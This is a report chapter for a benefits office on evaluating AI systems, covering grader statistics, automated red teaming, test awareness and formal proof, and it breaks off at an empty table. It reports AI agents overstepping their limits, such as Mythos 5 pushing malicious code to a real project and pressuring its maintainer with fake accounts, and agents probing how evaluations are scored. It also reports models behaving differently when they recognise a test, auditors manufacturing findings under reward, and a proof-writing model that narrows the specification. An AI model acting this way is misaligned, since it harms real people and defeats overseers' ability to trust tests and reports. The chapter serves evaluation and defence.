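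The office would have learned more from the caseworkers' 210 verdicts alone than it did by using the grader. Of those verdicts, 160, or 76%, were acceptances, with a margin of ±5.8 points.

Lee and colleagues calculated that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% before the corrected score can beat the same number of human labels used directly, even with unlimited machine scores. This threshold applies at a true pass rate of 50%, where the grader has its biggest advantage. At a pass rate of 76%, the threshold is about 88%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbots' answers, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether the corrected score can beat human labels alone depends on the task as well as the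 grader.

The formula's one advantage over the plain human average is that it still works when the summaries caseworkers judged contain a different share of bad ones from the summaries under test, but only if the grader's error rates are the same in both sets. The office could, for instance, collect extra bad summaries to measure specificity better.

The grader's error rates may change when the tool changes. Suppose the next version writes more fluently but omits just as much, so that the grader now catches only 40% of the bad summaries. The grader would pass about 87% of all summaries. If the office used the old error rates, it would calculate that 85% of the summaries were good and approve a version that was no better than the last.

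Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Fiedler summarises a grader's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.09 when judging one model's answers and 0.38 when judging another's. When Fiedler applied a single set of error rates to both models, one comparison confidently ranked the worse model higher. The correction divides by the quality score, so a poor grader magnifies any error in the assumed rates. The office should have people label a fresh sample from each major version.

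### Combining a few human labels with many machine scores

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same data more efficiently. It starts with the grader's average on the large set, then adds the average difference between human and machine verdicts on the labelled set:

```
estimate = machine average on the large set
           + average of (human verdict − machine verdict) on the labelled set
         = 0.82 + (160 − 172)/210
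         = 0.76
```

The grader passed 172 of the 210 labelled summaries and caseworkers accepted 160, so the grader's pass rate was 5.7 percentage points too high. The method subtracts this excess from 82%. The office doesn't need to know the grader's sensitivity or specificity, but the labelled summaries must be a random sample of the kind of summary being tested.

A refined version combines this estimate with the plain human average, using the weights that minimize variance. For the office, the methods compare as follows.

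| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, uncorrected | 82% | ±1.7 points, around the wrong value |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 76% | ±8.1 points |
| 210 human labels alone | 76% | ±5.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 76% | ±5.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weights | 76% | ±4.7 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the correction for sensitivity and specificity. Even the best method gives the office an interval of 72% to 81%, so the result is still unsettled. The uncorrected score has the smallest margin in the table and is the only one that would have led the office to approve the tool.

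With ideal weights, the method can never do worse than human labels alone. But the office must estimate the weights from its labels, and estimates from a small sample can be wrong. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that the method helps only if human and machine scores are correlated strongly enough. For data that follow a bell curve, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. That is 0.5 with six labels and 0.1 with 102. Pass-or-fail verdicts don't follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide, but the office's correlation of about 0.61 is well above the 0.07 that the formula gives for 210 labels.

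### Why a grader can rarely replace most of the human labels

Dorner and colleagues proved how much any such method can save. If ρ is the correlation between human and machine verdicts, then adding machine scores is worth at most as much as multiplying the number of human labels by

```
1 / (1 − ρ²)
```

For the office, ρ² is about 0.37, so the limit is 1.6. However many summaries the grader scores, combining its scores with the 210 human labels can give an estimate no more precise than about 333 human labels would give alone.

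Their main theorem applies when a grader agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the system it grades succeeds at its task. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so the multiplier is at most two. The office would still need at least half as many human labels as without a grader.

For example, suppose 90 of 100 summaries are acceptable and the grader gives the right verdict on 90 of the 100. In the best case, it catches all ten bad summaries but also rejects ten good ones, so half its rejections are wrong. The multiplier is then 1.8. If its ten mistakes are instead to pass all the bad summaries, it still agrees with people 90% of the time, but it passes everything and so provides no information.

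High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a grader is useful. The office's grader agrees with caseworkers on 182 of 210 summaries (87%), well above the tool's own success rate of 76%, so the theorem does not apply to it. Even so, the multiplier is only 1.6.

Dorner and colleagues found the same pattern on the MMLU and MT-Bench benchmarks. With pass-or-fail scores, the multiplier stayed below two except when leading models of the time graded a much weaker one. Those models are now old, but the proof does not depend on any particular model. A better grader helps only if it has improved more than the system under test, and agencies are buying better systems too.

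### Ways around the limit

The theorem assumes that judging an output is about as hard as producing it. Where judging is much easier, larger savings are possible. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum multiplier rises from two to four. This is a good reason for the office to give its grader the caseworkers' lists of facts.

The proof also assumes pass-or-fail scores. A grader that reports its confidence usually provides more information, but Dorner and colleagues show that a similar limit applies to prediction-powered inference with such graders. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) instead combines scores from several models and reports lower error for the same budget.

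Another assumption is that the estimate must be unbiased, meaning correct on average. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a little bias to reduce random error. They use the human labels to set a plausible range for the grader's error rates, then keep the estimate within it. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped cases by the grader's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. A 30% cut is equivalent to having roughly 40% more labels, which is useful but far from enough to replace people.

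Finally, the theorem assumes that people label a simple random sample. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested the alternatives on existing sets of human judgments, revealing only the labels that each method selected. As a simple starting point, they recommend sorting the outputs into about ten groups by machine score, having people judge the same proportion of each group, and averaging the human verdicts, with each group weighted by its size. The grader's scores help to choose the sample but are not included in the average.

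After this step, the best fixed correction of the kind used in prediction-powered inference reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Moving more labels to the groups where verdicts seemed most uncertain sometimes helped more, but it made estimates worse when the grader was confident about cases on which people's verdicts varied. With one adaptive method, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% to 94%of the time.

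The simple method would suit the benefits office because a caseworker can follow it, and a biased grader makes it less efficient but does not bias the result. A grader that returns only pass or fail would produce just two groups, so the office would want one that also reports a probability.

Much larger savings are possible when an evaluator has plenty of past results. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) choose each benchmark question based on the answers so far and earlier models' results. They needed up to five times fewer questions for the same precision. But their method relies on correct scores for the chosen questions, and they had data on more than 4,400 models, while the office has one tool and a handful of old versions.

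### Graders that compare two outputs

Some graders choose the better of two outputs instead of scoring each one. Evaluators then fit a statistical model that turns many such choices into a ranking. Graders tend to favour elaborate answers, and evaluators can try to correct for this by adding a term for elaboration to the statistical model and estimating the size of the bias from the data.

In July 2026, Xu and colleagues showed that this cannot work with comparisons alone. In their model, the log-odds that the grader prefers output A to output B are

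```
(quality of A − quality of B) + c × (elaboration of A − elaboration of B) + k
```

where c is the bias towards elaboration and k is the preference for whichever output comes first. Suppose the grader prefers an elaborate summary to a terse one 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. Perhaps the elaborate summary is better by one unit and the grader is unbiased. Or perhaps the two are equally good and the bias is worth one unit. Both explanations predict exactly the same choices, and so does every mixture of the two.

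More comparisons cannot determine c, because for any value of c some set of quality scores fits the verdicts equally well. The researchers confirmed this in 48 sets of real verdicts, and increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold made no difference. Software that reports a "debiased" ranking in effect relies on the assumption that elaborate answers are no better on average. When that assumption is false, the correction removes real differences in quality. The correction improved rankings on one public benchmark and worsened them on two others.

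Position bias is easier to handle because the evaluator can show the same pair in both orders. Xu and colleagues propose a similar method for elaboration bias, in which the evaluator writes the same content in a terse and an elaborate version. The two versions are equal in quality by design, so any preference between them must be bias. Otherwise, people can rate a small set of outputs, and the evaluator corrects for the bias only if doing so brings the ranking closer to theirs. With at least ten trusted ratings, this check never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 trials, although the researchers could not rule out an error rate of up to 6% from their sample.

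### How many human reviews to keep

Kim turns the relationship between human and machine scores into a planning formula. Let n* be the number of human reviews the office would need without a grader, N the total number of outputs the grader scores, and R² the squared correlation between human and machine scores. The number of human reviews needed with the grader is then

```
n = N × (1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)
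```

In Kim's example, R² is 0.70 and a study would need n* = 200 human reviews without a grader. With 2,000 machine scores, it would need only 65. The benefits office, with an R² of 0.37, would need about 131. Each additional machine score helps less, and the number of human reviews can never fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 in Kim's example.

The plan's weak point is its estimate of R², which normally comes from a small pilot. If the pilot estimate was 0.70 but the true value was 0.40, those 65 reviews would give about the same precision as 106 human reviews without a grader, not 200. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low R².

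People should also review more of the outputs on which the grader is less reliable. In Kim's example of two groups of 500, R² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The best split has people review 33 outputs from the first group and 61 from the second, for a total of 94, while a poor split needs 195 for the same precision. But the best split rarely saves much compared with sampling both groups at the same rate. The largest saving Kim found was about 13%, and it was around 2% when the groups differed only moderately.

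An office choosing between graders may first want to know how closely each one agrees with its staff. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find out with less labelling. Several other models score every output, and the method looks for a small subset in which the grader agrees with those models about as much as it does overall. People label only that subset. Compared with random selection, this reduced the average error by 18.7% and the number of labels needed by 32.5%. Unlike random selection, however, the method is not guaranteed to be correct on average, and it could fail if all the models share a blind spot. A random sample is easier to justify for a decision that the office may have to defend.

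Human labelling also has to continue after the first study. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses graders to reduce the cost of ranking models, but concludes that continued human sampling is important for reliable results.

All these calculations treat the human verdict as correct. Kim considers that reasonable when the property is well defined and reviewers disagree only because of occasional slips. It is much less reasonable for normative judgments, such as whether a response is safe for someone in distress, where Kim warns that expert review matters most. The benefits office could face a milder version of this problem if half its caseworkers think a summary must mention a late payment and the other half disagree. The grader's measured accuracy would then depend on who labelled the sample. More labels would give a more precise average of two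 incompatible standards, so officials need to settle the rubric before calculating how many reviews they need.

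## Automated search for failures and the problem of test awareness

A test set contains only the cases that someone thought to include. If none of the benefits office's test letters quotes a landlord's message that mentions an eviction, the office won't learn how the tool handles such a letter, however carefully people grade the results. In *automated red teaming*, a language model does much of a red team's searching for inputs that make a system fail.

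A fixed test gives every version of the tool the same letters, so the office can compare scores. In a search, each letter depends on how the tool handled the last one. Suppose one model, the *auditor*, writes a letter with the eviction in its final paragraph, and the tool's summary includes it. The auditor then moves the eviction into a quoted message from the landlord. This time the summary gives the wrong day, and a model grader marks it down. The auditor follows up by quoting two messages with different dates, and the summary leaves out the eviction.

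After three attempts, the office has a letter that makes the tool fail. A caseworker should check whether a real claimant might write something like it. If so, the office can add the letter to its fixed test set, and every later version of the tool will have to handle it correctly.

### Petri and Bloom

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool. The evaluator writes *seed instructions*, which describe in ordinary language a situation to explore. An auditor model then holds a long conversation with the system under test, playing the user and simulating any tools the system calls. A judge model scores the transcript for qualities such as deception and summarises it for people to read. Petri runs on Inspect, the British government's testing toolkit, according to The Decoder.

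Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a run with 181 seed instructions. Two auditor models tried each one, producing 362 transcripts per system, and three judge models from different companies scored every transcript.

Bloom is narrower. The evaluator names one behaviour, and Bloom measures how often it occurs and how severe it is. Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess* describes four automated stages: one agent interprets the description of the behaviour, another invents scenarios, and the later stages run the scenarios and score the results. In *Bloom* (2025), the tool's developers, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, report that its scores correlate strongly with their own hand-labelled judgments and reliably separate ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones.

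A strong correlation means that Bloom's judge and people rank transcripts in a similar order. They might still disagree about which transcripts are acceptable, because a judge that scored every transcript two points higher than people did would correlate perfectly with them. The Petri 2.0 release reports no comparison with human verdicts. An agency using either tool would need to check the judge against its own staff's labels.

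Petri 3.0, released in May 2026, separates the auditor from the system under test so that researchers can adjust each independently (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic has also integrated Bloom into Petri and handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. The transfer should make Petri's results easier to defend as evidence about Claude, since a vendor's own audit tool is an awkward basis for approving its product.

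Petri would suit a chatbot such as GOV.UK Chat better than the benefits office's tool, which handles one letter at a time and holds no conversations. The office could probably manage with a simple script that prompts a model to write harder letters.

### What a search can establish

One confirmed failure proves that a system can fail in that way, but a search that finds no failures proves much less. The auditor's letters are not a random sample of the post, so the rule of three does not apply. For the same reason, if the tool fails on 40 of the auditor's 500 letters, the 8% does not estimate its live failure rate. Anthropic similarly warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on a largely arbitrary mix of seed instructions.

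An auditor may also miss real failures. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) cites a benchmark on which auditing systems already in production largely failed on models that researchers had hardened against them. When an auditor finds no failures, its report should therefore include a record of what it tried and how long it searched.

People have to decide what counts as a failure before the search starts. The Decoder lists deception and whistleblowing among the problem behaviours that Petri found in its first tests. Most officials would call deception a fault, but they might disagree about a system that reports suspected wrongdoing without being told to. People have to settle that question when they write the seed instructions and scoring rules. They must also judge how severe each failure is, just as they decide how to weight errors in a fixed test.

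People also need to confirm what the auditor reports. Rosu and Wang trained auditors by rewarding them for results. Under the first two reward schemes, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same system worked better, and including harmless systems in the training kept false alarms low. An agency that pays a contractor for each fault its auditor finds could encourage the same behavior.

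NIST's testing centre divided this work sensibly when it looked for cheating in its own agent evaluations. A language model searched the logs, and people validated every case of successful cheating that NIST reported. Human validation removes false alarms but does not find cases the model missed.

Anthropic has run into that second problem. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real outside systems during tests. The search found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which staff discovered while gathering material for an outside evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

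### Why good behaviour under test may not carry over

*Test awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being evaluated, which may change its behaviour. Suppose an agent recognises a share a of its tests, and fails at rate g when it recognises a test and at rate f when it does not. The office observes

```
observed failure rate = a × g + (1 − a) × f
```

If the agent recognises 80% of its tests and never fails those, but fails 10% of the others, the observed failure rate is 2%. In live use, where there are no tests to recognise, the rate would be 10%. Running 2,000 tests would give a narrow confidence interval of about 1.4% to 2.6%, well below the live rate. More tests of the same kind cannot correct this, because the office doesn't know what share of the tests the agent recognises.

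Test awareness can also make an agent behave worse in a test than it would in real use. An agent that treats its surroundings as simulated may take actions it would avoid if it treated the people affected as real.

Most measurements count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning, so they miss any awareness that the model does not put into words. Using this kind of count, Petri 2.0 found that Gemini 3 Pro mentioned tests notably more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though much less often than the Claude models of late 2025. According to remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions*, Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, and found signs of test awareness in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, even when the model had written nothing about being tested.

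A later, stricter measurement counted only transcripts in which the internal evidence connected awareness to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures as 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to discount the model's good test results.

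### The British replay study

The strongest evidence that this matters comes from a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluation that went wrong in July 2026. AISI was testing agents on a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access on and some safety filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* records 122 runs across several models. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

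Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten, in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They restarted the agent from a summary of its earlier work and added information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers asked it directly, however, it usually replied that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they also added an explicit instruction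 not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

Most of the other models tested showed the same gap between answers and actions, so an agency should not accept an agent's correct answers about its rules as evidence that the agent will follow them.

The researchers then used Petri to run eight models through 100 simulated challenges. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise, and how often its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

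| Model | Attempted delivery | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of samples. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that their data cannot separate the two explanations.

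The two scores of zero also mean different things. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if those obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5's reasoning mainly cited scope and harm, which is more reassuring, but its score is harder to trust because the model showed awareness of being tested.

GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for the opposite reason, since the model might behave better if it believed the setting was real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has described its surroundings as simulated. In the original incident, Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated, but they were real.

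These results all come from cybersecurity challenges, with the models' usual cyber safeguards turned off. The researchers do not claim that the rates apply to other work. They also rely heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove the behaviour.

### Isolating the test and protecting the score

Also in July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal answers. METR had so many transcripts to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, put the cost of the analysis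 at roughly $400,000.

The scoring system therefore needs protection as well as the answer key. If the benefits office tests an agent that can open case files and draft payments, it should keep the scoring code and expected outputs on a separate machine that the agent's account cannot reach. It should send the agent's work for scoring only after the run ends. NIST also suggests setting clear rules in the task prompt, closing loopholes in the task's design and reviewing transcripts for cheating.

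Instructions to a model are no substitute for isolating it from real systems. In the four incidents Anthropic found, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Someone at the office should try to reach an outside address from the test machine before each major evaluation. The office should also use invented claimants and a copy of the payment system that cannot pay anyone. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) sets the right standard, which is that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

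Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that even AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. A benefits agency does not need to test for dangerous hacking skills and should leave that work to institutes with the staff to contain the agents.

### Three replies to test awareness

Evaluators can make tests more realistic. Petri 2.0 added more concrete seed instructions and a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite if one looks implausible. On Claude models, the two changes together cut stated test awareness by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the new instructions alone. After a 47.3% cut, a model that had stated awareness in 40% of transcripts would still do so in about 21%. Anthropic expects unstated awareness to fall too but has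 no firm evidence of how much.

To make the tests more realistic, the developers had made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and as a result some models missed them. Those models took less unprompted initiative, which could look like better behaviour. Some clues that a scenario is a test also can't be removed, because a test of whether an agent abuses its authority has to give it some authority.

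Petri's newer add-on, Dish, avoids many artificial clues by running the model inside the software that surrounds it in live use. According to Meridian Labs' *petri dish*, the model gets its real instructions and tools. This is useful to an agency even if test awareness is no concern, because it tests the product the agency will run. Real tools make isolation more important, but cutting off the internet may itself reveal the test.

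A second reply is to compare test results with live behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic added a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent. The most concerning behaviour emerged only after that review, in monitored use, partly because long tasks on a network are hard to reproduce in a short test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists monitoring of internal use and simulated deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

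The benefits office could compare an agent's error rate on test cases with its error rate on a random sample of live cases that staff check by hand. A higher live rate would be a reason to stop relying on the test score, though it would not prove test awareness, since the live cases might just be harder. However, the office would learn of the problem only after the agent had started handling real claims.

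Researchers can also detect awareness that a model never states by examining its internal workings, as Anthropic did to get the 29% and 43% figures. To learn whether this awareness affects behaviour, they can suppress the internal signal associated with being tested and see whether the model behaves worse. When Anthropic did this with some earlier models, their behaviour got worse. Most agencies would have to ask the vendor for the results of such an experiment.

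### Which government systems this affects

Test awareness does not apply to a simple classifier. A model that turns a claimant's message into an urgency score gives the same message the same score in a trial as in live use. Its test results can still mislead for other reasons, such as poor labels or unrepresentative test messages.

The benefits office's letter tool runs on a language model, which might recognise that a test letter is artificial. But the tool only summarises each letter and suggests an urgency, so it has little scope to behave differently in a test. The office can easily reduce the risk by testing with real redacted letters, in the same format and through the same scanners as the daily post. For a tool like this, unrepresentative test letters are probably a much bigger source of error than test awareness.

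Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use when the system is an agent that works through many steps, uses tools and can change records. A mistake by such an agent can also affect a claimant before anyone reads the output. The office should limit what the agent can do, for example by requiring a caseworker to release every payment, so that the claimant's safety does not depend on the agent behaving as it did in the test.

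## Formal proof and assurance cases

*Formal verification* is mathematical proof that a system or program satisfies a precisely written specification. For example, the rule that only a caseworker can release a payment is precise enough for software to prove that an agent can never break it. The proof would cover every permitted input, not just the ones someone tested.

Few of the benefits office's requirements are that precise. For the rest, officials have to argue from imperfect evidence. Safety engineers set out such arguments in a standard form called an assurance case.

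### Checking an eligibility rule with a solver

Suppose the office also pays an emergency housing grant. A household qualifies if it has an eviction notice and savings of no more than $6,000, or no more than $10,000 if it includes a child under five. With E for the notice, C for the young child and S for savings, the rule in logic is

```
E and ( S ≤ 6000 or (C and S ≤ 10000) )
```

A programmer writes this code:

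```
limit = 10000 if child_under_5 else 6000
eligible = eviction_notice and savings < limit
```

An analyst then uses a *solver*, a program that searches for values that meet a set of logical conditions. The analyst asks for a household that qualifies under the rule but not under the code, or the reverse. The solver returns a household with an eviction notice, no young child and savings of exactly $6,000. The code wrongly rejects this household. A test on a few hundred past claims could easily miss this mistake, because very few households have exactly that amount.

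The programmer changes `<` to `<=`, and the solver now reports that no such household exists. Without an eviction notice, a household fails under both versions. With a notice and no young child, a disagreement would require savings that are both above $6,000 and not above it. With a notice and a young child, the same contradiction arises at $10,000. These cases cover every household, so they prove that the two versions always agree, without the solver having to test every amount of savings.

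The solver has proved only that the code matches the formula. A lawyer still has to decide whether the formula matches the law, for instance whether "savings" includes a partner's account. The rule itself may also be unlawful, even if the program applies it exactly as written.

### Benefit and tax rules as code

*Rules as code* means turning legislation into a form that computers can run. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that most such projects are still pilots. They mainly cover rules that set exact conditions, such as who qualifies for a benefit or how much tax someone owes. New Zealand began its programme in 2018, and Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since that year. The French public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language designed for legislation.

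*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language in which programmers place each piece of code beside the legal paragraph it implements, so that a lawyer can compare the two. The language handles exceptions much as statutes do, with a general rule that holds unless a higher-priority exception applies. For the housing grant, the $6,000 limit would sit beside one paragraph and the exception for young children beside another. The researchers proved that their method for translating Catala into other programming languages is correct, but programmers can still misread the statute.

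A related French project, *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, reverse-engineered the tax authority's software and checked its own new version against the authority's private tests. Passing those tests is good evidence that the new software reproduces the old calculations. If the old calculations misapplied the law, the new ones could do the same.

Language models can now draft the code. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that language models translate the law, formal systems verify the result and people adjudicate. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) is the developers' own account of a system for eligibility rules. A model reads the legislation and writes rules with citations to the source, and a solver then applies the rules to each applicant. The model takes no part in individual decisions, so the same facts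 always produce the same result.

Translating the law into logic is the weak step. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites research in which models merging amendments into German statutes got only half of the single steps exactly right. If one model writes both the formula and the program, both may contain the same misreading, which the solver would not detect. The office could instead have a lawyer and a model formalise each paragraph separately, then use the solver to find where the two versions differ. Each difference would be illustrated by a specific household, which a policy official could rule on much more easily than a page of logic.

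### Limits on what an agent may do

Access rules, like eligibility rules, suit proof because people can state them exactly. Suppose the office lets members of its payments team draft and release payments. An administrator adds the agent's account to the team so that the agent can draft payments. A solver searching for a permitted request in which the agent releases a payment would find one at once. The office could then separate the two permissions and repeat the check whenever the policy changes.

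This proof holds however the agent reasons and whether or not it recognises a test. But it assumes that the live system enforces the policy the solver checked. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, a misconfiguration had connected test machines to the internet, and a proof about the intended configuration would not have revealed that. Someone should still log in as the agent and try to release a payment.

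### Bounded properties of neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function, so some things can be proved about it too. A typical property is that changing each pixel of an image by up to a fixed amount will not alter the label the network gives it. A verifier calculates the range of values each part of the network can take over all the permitted changes. If the final range excludes every wrong label, the property holds. If the range is too wide to tell, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, which can take a very long time.

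Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight teams a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems on the main track, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

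That 94% doesn't apply to neural networks in general, because the entrants voted on which problems to include in the main track. The networks are also small by current standards. The aircraft collision avoidance networks have 300 neurons and five inputs. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, while language models that summarise text commonly have billions.

Some small networks are difficult to verify too. In the proposer's own run of one benchmark, α,β-CROWN timed out on about 5% of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. One of the benchmark's image classifiers labelled 84% of its test images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 66% that the label would stay correct under tiny changes to the image.

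The benchmark closest to the office's work, safeNLP, uses networks of about 4,000 parameters that sort sentences into two classes. A language model turns each sentence and a set of paraphrases into points in a 30-dimensional space. The researchers take the smallest box that contains those points, and the verifier tries to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same label. The office could do this for a small urgency classifier. The proof would cover the whole box, but a claimant might describe an eviction in words that map to a point outside it.

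A verifier cannot prove that a summary "includes everything important in the letter", because nobody can write that specification as a formula.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early-stage tool with a late bug, gave 955 such answers, and the winner gave one. Organisers can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a tool reports that none exists, they usually have no independent answer to check it against. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

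### How AI has changed the cost

The tool that came second, vibecheck, was written largely by an AI coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used the agent to build it in two months, and it overtook tools that other groups had developed for years. It settled 3,108 problems on the main track, only 56 fewer than the winner, and had no incorrect results. Bak is a specialist who had already built another verifier and helps organise the competition, so an agency's IT team should not expect to match this.

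Language models can now also write long formal proofs. Nobody has to trust the model, because a small program checks every step. Writing a specification and agreeing on it still takes a lot of work. For the housing grant, the solver needs less than a second, but lawyers might spend days deciding what counts as savings.

Making proofs easier to produce also brings a new risk. A model told to make a proof succeed could narrow the specification, for example by assuming that nobody has savings of exactly $6,000. The checker would still accept the proof, so someone who understands the rule should reread the specification after each change.

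### The argument for proof-based safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof to the effects of AI systems on the world. The approach has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may limit the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

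The best argument for formal proof is that testing can establish little about rare failures, or about agents that recognise a test. A proof covers situations that nobody tested and doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The agent could submit each proposed action with a proof that the action is safe, and a simple gatekeeper program could block any action whose proof fails. Nobody would have to analyse the agent's billions of parameters. This becomes more practical as models get better at writing proofs.

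The main objection is that terms such as "harm" and "fair treatment" have no agreed specification. One official might call the letter tool fair if changing the claimant's name never changes the urgency flag. Another might want it to miss the same share of urgent letters in every language. A tool can meet the first standard and fail the second. Given a precise enough description of the tool and the letters, a solver could check either standard, but officials would have to choose which one to require.

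The world model may also be wrong. Suppose the office proves that every tenant who reports an eviction will get a call in time, and the proof uses a model in which flagged letters reach a caseworker within a day. Over a holiday weekend, the letters take three days. The proof is still valid, but a tenant is evicted before anyone calls.

Supporters can reply that a world model can include uncertainty about delays and software can raise an alarm when events depart from the model. This is a good answer for delays, which are easy to measure, but it does not settle what counts as harm. Proof is therefore most useful to the office for narrow limits whose meaning nobody disputes, such as a ban on the agent releasing payments.

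### An assurance case for the letter tool

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it. Engineers in safety-critical industries have used such cases for more than fifty years, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). The case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

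The *claim* is a statement that is either true or false. The *evidence* is test results, proofs, logs and other records. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For the letter tool, the top claim might be that it is fit to help caseworkers sort the post and prepare claims. The argument would be that urgent letters reach staff quickly, most summaries are good, and staff can correct the remaining mistakes before they affect anyone. That argument depends on four smaller claims, and the evidence given for them here is invented.

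| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
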